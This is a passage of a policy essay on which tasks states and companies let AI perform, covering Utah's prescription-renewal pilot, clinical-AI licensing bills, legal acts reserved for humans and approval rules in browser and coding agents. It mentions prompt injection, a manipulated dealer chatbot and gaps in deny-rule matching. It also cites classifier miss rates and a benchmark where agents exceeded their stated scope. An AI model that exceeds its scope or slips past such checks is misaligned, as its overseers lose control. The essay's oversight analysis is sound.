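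Utah has meanwhile opened more tasks to AI. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three more trials, announced in October, that cover acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the acne system, from Nolla Health, can write a patient's first prescription, with three stages of review by doctors. None of the three trials appears to have published results.

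### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its members asked the state to suspend the trial. They called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" and argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, and that blood thinners can become dangerous if someone develops an ulcer (Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

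The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed concerns about the first phase but not about what would follow. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to renewals without a doctor's prior review, and argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

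The Office's better argument is that requiring full medical records would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than existing refill services. In its May memo, the Office noted that doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency supply without the prescriber's authorisation. The requirement could also exclude many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. But the Office conceded that missing records matter most for long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both.

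Outside security testers found potential weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system could exploit. The Office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits stop the system from dispensing controlled substances. This gives honest patients some reassurance, but the claim about typical users doesn't cover people who try to deceive the system, and some of the medicines on the list are dangerous if misused.

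Supporters of AI prescribing, such as Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which drafts laws to license medical AI, suspect that doctors are protecting their incomes. Meier made this argument to the Associated Press. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, as North Carolina's dentists did, but Doctronic has an equally obvious interest in taking it over. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after doctors found some referrals too cautious. Approving more might be right for patients, but it would also mean the company needs less of doctors' time, so someone outside the company should check the change.

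Utah also can't waive federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, but Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the agency for permission.

### Bills to license AI as a practitioner

Two advocacy organisations, the Cicero Institute and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), want states to go beyond temporary trials. Cicero is a pro-AI think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. ALEC brings together state legislators and businesses to promote model bills. It posted the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft submitted by a member. The draft shares most of its text with Cicero's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have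 introduced licensing bills, many based on Cicero's template.

The model law would license the company that runs an AI system as a new kind of healthcare provider. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the patient's condition and on which of four roles the system has. Informational AI supplies facts without suggesting an action. Advisory AI suggests diagnoses or treatments for a person to consider. Supervised AI acts while a licensed human can intervene, and fully autonomous AI acts without anyone supervising each case.

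| Patient's condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence | Licence if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No licence | Licence if its advice replaces independent judgment | Licence | Licence |

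Doctronic's renewals would need a licence in every phase. But a chatbot that suggested treatments directly to people with diabetes could avoid needing one by leaving the final choice to them, even if most users followed its advice. This gives companies a reason to relabel their products as advisory. The table also has no cell for prohibited uses, so a company could in principle get a licence for AI that treats heart attacks without supervision.

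A new company would start with a two-year provisional licence in a sandbox. The state would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days, and the law would limit damages for harms such as pain and suffering during the sandbox period.

An earlier Cicero bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, proposed an independent licensing board with 11 members. In the August 2026 version, a state official would issue the licences and a nine-member board would advise. Four members would be licensed health professionals, four would have expertise in fields such as technology, ethics or patient safety, and one would represent the public. The governor could remove any of them without cause.

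The board's main power is to approve or block new restrictions. Two-thirds of the board, or six of its nine members, must approve any general rule that materially limits what licensed AI may do or makes it materially harder to enter the market, so the four health professionals and the public member could not pass a restriction by themselves. The official must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive way of addressing it. A rule that loosens the limits does not need this vote.

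Cicero presents the supermajority as protection against professionals who want to shut out competitors. But it doesn't guard against AI companies, which can gain from weak rules. Requiring the same evidence to loosen a limit as to tighten it would be more even-handed. The official could still suspend one company's licence without the supermajority, but closing a whole task to AI after several products had failed would be much harder.

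### When to open a task, and when to close it again

The alternative is to keep a task reserved until legislators decide otherwise. Legislators debate in public and can hear from doctors and patients before a trial starts, whereas Utah's medical board found out about this one after it had started. But legislatures and ministers are slow to change lists of reserved tasks. Ontario's restriction on psychotherapy took more than twelve years to have any effect, and England's government refused the only addition the Legal Services Board has proposed. A reservation with no exceptions can also block the research that legislators would need, as the Illinois therapy ban does.

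Utah's arrangement combines the two fairly well, at least on paper. The Office can relax a rule for one company, but only the legislature or the responsible agency can change it for everyone, and the Office reports its findings to legislators each year. Testing AI on a task on a small scale and then asking legislators to open the task to AI seems better than either a permanent ban or a law that presumes AI may do the work.

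Before removing renewals from the reserved list, a state should have doctors who don't work for the company review a random sample of cases, using the patients' full records and without seeing what the system recommended. If they found no serious errors in 3,000 renewals, the state could be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. That could still mean up to 100 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals, so the state would also need to know how often doctors make serious errors when renewing prescriptions.

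To answer that, the state could randomly assign eligible patients who agreed to take part to either the AI system or ordinary renewal by a doctor, then use insurance and hospital records to compare missed doses, side effects and hospital stays. If the AI group had no more serious harm than the doctor group and missed fewer doses, the case for opening the task to AI would be strong. The result would apply only to the medicines and the version of the system in the trial, so a major update should require more testing.

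The state should need less evidence to pause the system than to approve it, since patients can go back to doctors while the state investigates. Good reasons for a pause would include a serious injury from a mistake that an ordinary review would have caught, a rise in hospital stays, or a company hiding an incident. If the problem involved only blood thinners, the state could return those renewals to doctors and let the system keep renewing the other drugs on the list. The state would be justified in keeping the task reserved for doctors if the company couldn't fix the fault and show in a new test that it was fixed.

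Closing the task to AI would become harder as more people relied on the system. With a few hundred patients, Doctronic's own doctors could probably take over within days. If AI had handled most of Utah's renewals for five years, clinics might no longer have the staff to do them, and a sudden ban could leave thousands of people without medicine. A state that wants to be able to reverse its decision therefore has to make sure enough doctors and pharmacists can still do the work.

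## Proposals to list legal acts that AI may not perform

Utah let AI take over a medical task and is checking the results. Some lawyers and legislators have instead listed legal acts that AI should not perform on its own. Their lists cover contracts, lawsuits and court judgments, and their reasons differ a lot.

### Contracts that an agent could not make

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal on contracts. It starts with a permissive rule for the European Union, under which a contract would not fail merely because no person reviewed the AI agent's actions, and whoever deploys the agent would normally have to honour the contract. EU law already requires member states to recognise electronic contracts, but it has no general rule on who is responsible when software agrees to one without human supervision.

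The list is an exception to this rule. It could cover disposals of core assets, structural corporate acts (presumably including mergers), and commitments above a set value, perhaps €1 million, depending on the sector. For each type of act, the law would either bar agents completely or require "heightened safeguards", which Hacker and Holweg don't describe.

Hacker and Holweg don't set out a formal test for what belongs on the list, but their reason for having one implies that it depends on how much damage a single act could do if the agent made a mistake or somebody manipulated it. Overpaying for printer paper would do little harm, but selling a company's only factory might ruin the company. One form of manipulation is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. Hacker and Holweg also mention a chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website that a user manipulated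 into accepting an absurd offer.

German business law sets a similar limit on human agents. A firm's general agent has no authority to sell the whole enterprise or its land, even if the buyer believes otherwise. Buyers can find this out before they negotiate, which is the main advantage of a fixed list.

The value threshold would be easy to apply but also easy to evade by splitting the task. An agent could place twelve orders of €90,000 each, committing its owner to €1.08 million without reaching the limit. The law could apply the limit to the total of all orders in a month, but a supplier who received one of them wouldn't know about the other eleven and couldn't tell whether its contract was valid. An agent might also grant a 50-year lease on the factory instead of selling it.

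Hacker and Holweg suggest that the whole regime might be optional for the parties. That would make it easier for governments to accept, but a seller hoping to exploit a careless buyer's agent could then insist on ordinary contract law.

### The traffic light, and who bears the loss

The list covers only a few drastic acts. For everything else, Hacker and Holweg propose an "authority traffic light". In their abstract, they describe it as authorising tasks in stages according to operational risk. In the detailed version, the business deploying an agent chooses in advance one of several standard grades of authority. The agent then shows its grade to people as a colour and to other software as a machine-readable certificate. Hacker and Holweg don't say which tasks would get which colour.

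Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares. The airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate agent, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. Under the traffic light, the chatbot could have signalled that it sold ordinary tickets but had no authority to give discounts, and any discount it promised would have been void. This would have protected the airline but not the customer, who would have had to realise, while booking a flight to a funeral, that a coloured symbol overrode what the chatbot had just told them.

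The table applies the scheme to an invented furniture company that privately tells its purchasing agent to spend no more than €20,000.

| What the agent does | Must the company honour the deal? |
|---|---|
| Orders €15,000 of timber | Yes |
| Orders €60,000 of timber from a supplier who has no way of knowing the limit | Yes |
| Orders €60,000 of timber after its certificate showed the supplier the limit | No |
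| Agrees to sell the company's only factory | No, if the law bars agents from selling core assets |

A contract made in breach of the list would therefore not bind the company, and the other side would lose the deal. In most of the professional regimes, a breach leads to a fine or the loss of a licence instead. Hacker and Holweg don't explain whether a buyer who had already spent money on surveyors could recover it.

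The list could also tempt companies to cheat. A company might let its agent agree to buy €2 million of steel and then, if the price fell, declare the contract void because software had made it. A court could prevent this by refusing to apply the ban in favour of a company that had hidden its use of an agent. Hacker and Holweg's exception for bad faith covers only the other side's conduct.

The scheme avoids the question of whether AI agents can be agents under agency law, which governs people who act for others. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that they cannot, though some scholars disagree. Hacker and Holweg attribute the software's acts directly to whoever deployed it, so the software needs no legal status.

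Agency law also has an older rule that a human agent may not delegate their authority without the principal's permission, except for purely mechanical acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this rule does not govern AI agents that create other agents, but argues that the reason for it may apply even more strongly to them, because they can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them. Creating sub-agents therefore seems a good candidate for a list of prohibited acts, but Hacker and Holweg's categories do not include it.

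In *The Interposition Problem*, an essay on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion site, Stefano Valente proposes a "non-delegable core" of acts that an agent may not perform unless a person authorises the specific act. The user's general consent would not be enough, however capable the system was. The test considers both whether the act is irreversible and whether it expresses something essential about who the user is. The proposed minimum list includes irreversible medical decisions, public statements with legal or serious reputational consequences, and "legal and contractual commitments".

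The last category, contractual commitments, is far too wide, since it includes buying a bus ticket. Valente warns that people constantly asked for confirmation start approving everything unread, and this list would produce many requests. The list also covers irrevocable payments above a threshold, but the user chooses the threshold. Someone who set it at €10 million would have consented in advance to almost every such payment, and the proposal was supposed to rule out that kind of advance consent.

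### Should a machine be able to judge?

England's list of reserved legal activities does not include judging, so any bar on machine judges there has to come from another source. In a lecture in Sydney in August 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales and sat on the *Mazur* appeal, argued that courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people who have not given fully informed consent (Vos, 2026, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*).

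Vos thinks lawyers and judges must embrace AI, and expects litigants to come to trust machine decisions once these prove at least as reliable as human ones. Someone might reasonably prefer a free decision in minutes to waiting a year or more for a judge's. Vos suggests that machines could start with fairly mechanical questions, such as the damages for an injury or the value of a minority shareholder's shares. People already accept something similar on eBay, which by his account decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention.

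Vos has no objection in principle when competent commercial parties agree to such a process, but he thinks forcing people to use one is different. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and in his view an AI system can probably never be one. He acknowledges that some people disagree, so he also argues, without relying on the Convention, that the right to a human judge is so deeply entrenched in the constitution that only legislation could remove it.

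This second argument is safer but proves less, because it shows only that English judges can't hand their cases to software on their own initiative, not that Parliament would be wrong to let them. That conclusion depends on Vos's broader claim that human judgment is essential to the rule of law, which he asserts more than he defends in the lecture. He leaves some details open, including whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

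Vos also finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the "most difficult" problem. Few people object to a judge using AI for legal research, but the same software can also recommend who should win, much faster than the judge can check its answer. He predicts that a judge presented with 1,000 decisions will inevitably end up approving the machine's recommendations.

European data protection law has a similar weakness. As Vos notes, it gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation can add a nominal human sign-off and claim that the decision was not "solely" automated.

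### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is private judging, in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. According to Vos, it handles claims up to a limit of either $25,000 or $50,000. The system evaluates the merits and drafts the decision, called an award. A human arbitrator then checks the draft's reasoning and result.

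Whether the human or the machine decides depends on what the reviewer reads. Suppose a builder claims $18,000 for extra work under a contract that requires written approval for extras. The customer approved the work in an email on page 140 of the documents, but the system overlooked it, so the draft rejects the claim for lack of written approval. An arbitrator who has read the documents first will probably catch the mistake, but one who tests only the draft's reasoning will sign it, because the reasoning is sound on the facts the draft gives.

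It seems fair to call the first arbitrator's award machine-made and the second's machine-assisted, although the two awards would look the same to the parties. Reading everything also uses up some of the savings that make the service attractive for small claims. The Association could still save the time spent writing awards, but it would be under pressure to save the reading time too.

To test how carefully arbitrators review the drafts, one could give them the files from closed cases, plant a serious error in some of the drafts, and count how many errors they find. This would be a better check than counting how often they change the drafts, because a low figure could mean either careless arbitrators or excellent drafts.

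### California's ban on delegating legal work

California has gone further than Vos. In September 2026, its governor approved SB 574, a bill from Senator Thomas Umberg that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis of the January version, described the bill as guidelines for lawyers and arbitrators, but the final law includes outright bans.

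According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), lawyers may not delegate "the practice of law" to generative AI, and arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to it. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties.

The ban for lawyers may change less than its wording suggests. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, quotes the law firm Holland & Knight's view that AI may still help with research, drafting, document review and similar work, as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. This is close to the English position after *Mazur*, and compliance is just as hard to check from outside a lawyer's firm.

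The rule on citations is much more precise. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, including those supplied by a paralegal or copied from an old brief. An earlier version of the bill required the lawyer to have "read and verified" each citation, but the legislature removed "read and". Holland & Knight thinks a reasonable check may still include confirming that the case supports the point, which is hard to do without reading at least part of the case.

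The arbitrator rule appears to prohibit the American Arbitration Association's system, since weighing the merits is plainly part of making a decision. Reed Smith, another law firm, read an earlier version of the rule as stopping California-based arbitrations from using the system. The official summary mentions no exception for parties who agree, so two companies that both wanted a cheap AI-drafted award might be unable to get one, whereas Vos would let them.

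The law also restricts the arbitrator, not the parties. If two companies agreed to accept the output of a system with no human involved, there might be no arbitrator to break the rule, although a court might refuse to enforce the result as an award. Like the Illinois therapy act, the law most clearly prohibits arrangements that include a qualified person. It covers only generative AI, so it may not apply to a conventional program that values shares by formula.

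Public judges face less restriction than arbitrators. An earlier version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether anyone had relied on generative AI in preparing a ruling, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The final law only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard in public.

### Two reasons to list an act

People who want to reserve an act for humans may think that machines do it badly, or that the people affected are owed a human decision however well machines do it. Hacker and Holweg base their list mainly on the risk of machine error and manipulation, while Vos argues from what litigants are owed.

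The difference matters because AI is improving. Suppose human judges get 8 in every 100 small claims wrong and an AI system gets 12 wrong. People who support reserving these cases for human judges purely for accuracy then have reason to keep the reservation, but if a later version gets only 4 wrong, they should want to end it. Someone who believes that litigants have a right to a human judge has no reason to change their mind, because that right does not depend on the error rate.

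Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, defend the second reason as it applies to government decisions. They also use the term "non-delegable core", but for them it is about who must answer for a decision that exercises public authority, "not about the quality of algorithmic output". Their version may be less demanding than Vos's, because a minister could answer to the public for a benefits system that decides claims automatically, even though no human had decided the claims.

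The best objection to the first reason, that machines make more mistakes, is that it supports testing rather than a fixed list. A regulator should measure the mistakes and allow AI to perform the act once it does better than people. Vos warns against illogically holding AI to a different standard from people, who are also biased and make errors. Under a fixed list, people could keep getting worse decisions for years after the evidence favored AI.

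This objection is strong for small claims but weaker for selling a factory. A company can't learn much about the risk of manipulation from an average error rate, because an attacker looks for the one trick that works. An agent that negotiates 9,999 contracts perfectly could still be tricked into giving the factory away in the next one. Few companies sell factories often, so having a director read the contract would take little time. It therefore makes sense to reserve a short list of rare and potentially disastrous acts for humans, even if agents are usually better negotiators.

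The best objection to the second reason is that the right can harm the people who hold it. Someone injured in a road accident might wait a year for a judge who is more likely than the software to get the damages wrong. This person gives up more accuracy as AI improves. Engin and colleagues accept that a state fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's outcomes.

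Vos's consent rule answers much of this objection, because the injured person could choose the machine. But someone who can't pay the rent while waiting for a judge isn't choosing very freely. A government could let the queues grow until nearly everyone consented, so the right to a human judge is worth little unless the hearing comes within a reasonable time.

Nominal sign-off is also a bigger problem if the parties are owed a human judgment than if the only aim is accuracy. A judge who approves excellent software's decisions without reading them does little harm to accuracy, but the parties have not received a human judgment, even when the result is right.

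### A bill that lets users set the limits

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed leaving most of these choices to the user. He released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). It would give people a right to have an AI agent shop, post and manage their account settings on large online platforms, defined in the draft as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers.

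The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* requires the user's authorisation to be "scope-limited" and revocable. Its sections on delegation and agents' duties contain no fixed list of forbidden acts. But the FTC could set the scope of agents' access in "specific commercial settings", taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety. It might use this power to stop agents from taking out loans, for example, so the bill could eventually produce a list without Congress writing one.

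The draft also bars an agent from acting in a way that will cause its users reasonably foreseeable harm, and no contract or consent can waive this duty. This duty is about as vague as the harm clause in Ontario's health law, but unlike that clause, it is not accompanied by a list of specific acts. Providers would have good reason to be careful, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

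The draft's rule on sub-agents is close to the old rule in agency law. An agent needs the user's express and specific permission before passing its authority to another company's AI system. The wording seems to let a provider divide the work among its own agents without that permission.

The bill does not specify when an agent can bind its user or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses from unauthorised acts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. A limit on the type of act would not have helped, because the agent stayed within its scope. Under Hacker and Holweg's scheme, the user would normally have to pay. The bill is still before a Senate committee.

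A user who sets a spending limit also needs the agent to obey it. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the technical infrastructure around AI agents already constrains them, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. On that view, a $200 limit would protect the user better if the system blocked larger payments than if the user only had a right to complain about them afterwards.

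## Approval lists in deployed AI agents

A limit on an AI agent, such as a $200 spending cap, is useful only if something enforces it. Developers mainly use permissions and approval prompts. Permissions are technical settings that control which tools, data or actions an agent can use. Approval prompts stop an agent until a person allows its next action. The companies behind the most widely used agents have written lists of both.

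### What three browser agents may do

OpenAI merged its early agent, Operator, into another product, which it later withdrew. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own browser on a remote computer. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini do similar work inside the Chrome browser.

The table compares the companies' rules for some common actions. It draws on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and an April 2026 copy of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

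| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT Work's browser | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a page | Runs freely in automatic mode, with a safety check | Runs freely once the user allows the site | Aims to ask first on sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
| Filling in a form | Asks before entering sensitive information | Runs freely unless the form creates a commitment | Aims to ask before submitting |
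| Making a payment | Refuses | Asks first | May hand the final step to the user |
| Creating an account | Refuses | Asks first | May hand this step to the user |
| Permanently deleting emails or files | Refuses | Asks first | Aims to ask before changing the user's data |

The companies largely agree on which acts are risky but differ on how strict to be. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. Like Hacker and Holweg's list of contracts, these criteria depend on the damage an act can do, not on the training needed to do it well.

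Users can loosen many of the rules. Claude in Chrome has a "Skip all approvals" mode with no automatic checks on the agent's actions, although Anthropic still prohibits payments and the other acts that Claude refuses. For connected services such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every action to allowing all supported actions without asking. Intermediate settings let ChatGPT read freely or take "low-risk" actions. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, editing a file or changing who can see it may need more review.

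These lists contain little about professional work. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from "providing investment or financial advice", but its list of prohibited actions doesn't include legal or medical advice. OpenAI's rules apply to law and medicine mainly when a task involves making a commitment or handling sensitive data. ChatGPT may need approval to share someone's health records with another service, but the same rules don't cover telling the user what a blood test means.

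### Instructions and permissions

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a flight for no more than £300. The user could paste their card details into the conversation and tell the agent to stay within the budget. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the limit then depends on the model. The agent might do something unexpected, or a web page might contain planted instructions that lead it to overspend.

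South and colleagues propose instead that the user authorise the agent to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit. If the model attempts a £900 payment above that limit, whether by mistake or because somebody tricked it, the payment will fail because the service controls whether it goes through.

Their proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard many people have used to let an app read their online calendar. The user issues a digital credential that identifies both the user and the agent and states what the agent may do. The service checks the credential before acting on a request and keeps a record that others can inspect later.

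The service can also learn the agent's limits from the credential. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it like a doctor and sends it a file that includes a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning. If the credential had shown that the agent couldn't watch videos, the portal could have requested a human review.

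Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can limit it through instructions or permissions. If a user types "wait until I review before deploying", a second model, called a classifier, will block attempts to release the software. But the classifier finds this limit by rereading the conversation, so Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear if the system shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic tells users who want "a hard guarantee" to write a deny rule instead. The program around the model enforces these rules, and Anthropic says that instructions in a prompt don't change what the program allows.

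Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that adherence to a stated scope ranged from 34.4% to 86.7% across eight AI models under heavy pressure to finish their tasks.

Enforced rules have gaps too. A deny rule matches a command by its wording, and Anthropic says that in one setting, Claude can run commands in forms that the rules don't match. This is much like relabelling. It would be safer to remove the agent's access to whatever it might damage, because then the form of the command wouldn't matter.

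### Payments and legal advice

Payments are fairly easy to control because they usually pass through a bank or a payment service. The request contains an amount and a recipient, and ordinary software can check both against set limits without interpreting the agent's reason for paying.

Payments are harder to control when an agent uses a browser like a person, because it may pay by clicking a button marked "Continue" that looks like any other. According to 9to5Google, Google uses a fixed check against a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, before its agent may visit them. Before a purchase, however, the agent "will try to pause". The site check works every time for listed sites, but the pause seems to depend on the agent recognising that it is about to buy something.

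A letting agency might use an AI agent to answer tenants' emails. If a tenant asks about a notice telling him to leave his flat, the agent could reply, "The date on your notice is 31 March," or "The notice is valid, so you have to leave by 31 March." The second reply is much closer to legal advice, and if it is wrong, the tenant could give up his home unnecessarily. But both replies are emails to the same person, so a permission to send email covers both.

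The agency could forbid all emails to tenants, but then the agent would be nearly useless. It could instead have a second AI model read each draft and stop any that contain legal advice. That model would sometimes be wrong, and the agency would still have to define legal advice, which is harder than choosing a payment limit. Anthropic's ban on financial advice has the same problem. A user might ask Claude which of two savings accounts pays more interest, and then which one to choose. It isn't obvious when Claude would start giving advice.

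It is easier to reserve the formal act that follows the advice. The agency could let its agent discuss notices but withhold access to the system that issues them. The agent would then be unable to start an eviction, but it could still give a tenant bad information about one. England's list of reserved legal activities has a similar limitation, because it covers issuing a claim but not advising someone to bring it.

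### Where Singapore and Canada want human approval

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Canadian government have published guidance on which actions need a person's approval. Singapore's is for any organisation that uses agents, and Canada's is for federal departments.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes acts, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in health care or law. It also recommends approval for irreversible acts, such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Organisations may let users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price.

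IMDA also wants a person to approve unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. None of the professional lists has an equivalent. They reserve types of task, such as setting a fracture, whereas under this rule choosing a route needs approval only if the route is unusual. To apply the rule, an organisation needs a record of what its agent normally does.

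The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for a confirmation step whenever an agent changes something in a system, such as by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. The only exception is for actions that have a demonstrably low impact and are trivially easy to reverse. The guide also says departments should give agents read-only access by default where possible, and add the power to act only for the step that needs it.

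How much work the rule creates will depend on the Canadian exception. An agent that corrects a postcode in a database could qualify for it if the department keeps the old version. An agent that emails the public probably wouldn't, since nobody can reliably take back an email. If an agent's main job is to answer letters, a person would have to approve most of its work.

A case study in a Government of Canada guide shows how an agent can accidentally perform a task reserved for humans. Officials want the agent only to draft replies, but in their ticketing system, certain reply actions also mark a case as closed. During a busy period, the agent starts closing cases, and some people don't get the help they asked for. The guide's solution is to remove the agent's power to send final replies or change a case's status, and to pause it automatically if it tries.

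Both governments expect people to tire of giving approvals. Canada tells departments to plan how much oversight they will need and who will do it. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses could mean that reviewers are approving without reading but, as with the AI arbitrator's drafts, they could also mean that the work is good. An organisation can therefore use these figures only to decide where to investigate.

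IMDA also recommends that agents stop when no approver is available. The Toronto clinic's prescription stamp had no such safeguard and still worked while the doctor was abroad.

### Whether people read the prompts

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Participants often wanted AI to do much of a task while a person stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final say. However, data suggest that people do not always use that final say well.

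The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading the prompts. But by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval.

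Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some kind of fatigue probably explains this drop. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six that the classifier missed.

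The experiment's testers worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not destroy anything they cared about, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. Even so, if careful people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

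Anthropic responded by giving most of the approvals to the classifier. This "auto mode" has been the default in Claude Code for most subscribers since August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to give software a task it had reserved for people.

Switching to the classifier probably makes users safer if they were approving everything anyway. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the switch was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that attacked it with synthetic examples, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends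 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to engage more with larger questions. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. This suggests that they were reading the plans, but it doesn't show that they were good at spotting danger, because many of them may have just wanted the work done differently. A developer who wants real human judgment should probably ask for it only a few times, about decisions that people understand and care about, rather than for every command.

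### A thousand actions a week

Suppose the imaginary letting agency's AI agent takes 1,000 actions a week, including reading emails, answering tenants, booking repairs, updating records and paying bills. The agency's manager needs three minutes to review each action properly.

With a short list, the manager reserves 5% of the actions, such as large payments, notices to tenants and rent changes. With a long list, the manager adds nearly every outgoing message and record change, which brings the share to 40%.

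| Share of actions reserved | Approvals a week | Time at three minutes each | Time for each approval if the manager has only 2.5 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 40% | 400 | 20 hours | 22.5 seconds |

Reviewing the longer list would take half of a full-time employee's hours. If the manager can spare only 2.5 hours, adding routine messages leaves less time for the dangerous actions already on the list, so the longer list may be less safe than it looks. A notice to leave would get 22.5 seconds instead of three minutes, unless the manager knew to skip the other requests. The result could be much like the bulk sign-offs alleged at Cigna.

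The company Dayos took review time into account when it designed an agent for its internal IT requests, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Since a single request may involve many separate actions, an engineer can approve one fix instead of every command.

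The letting agency could reduce the work in the same way. Its manager might approve a complete plan for replacing a boiler, including the contractor, the price and the date, and then let the AI agent send the messages and update the records. This would replace perhaps a dozen approvals with one that the manager is more likely to read.

### Payments in three parts

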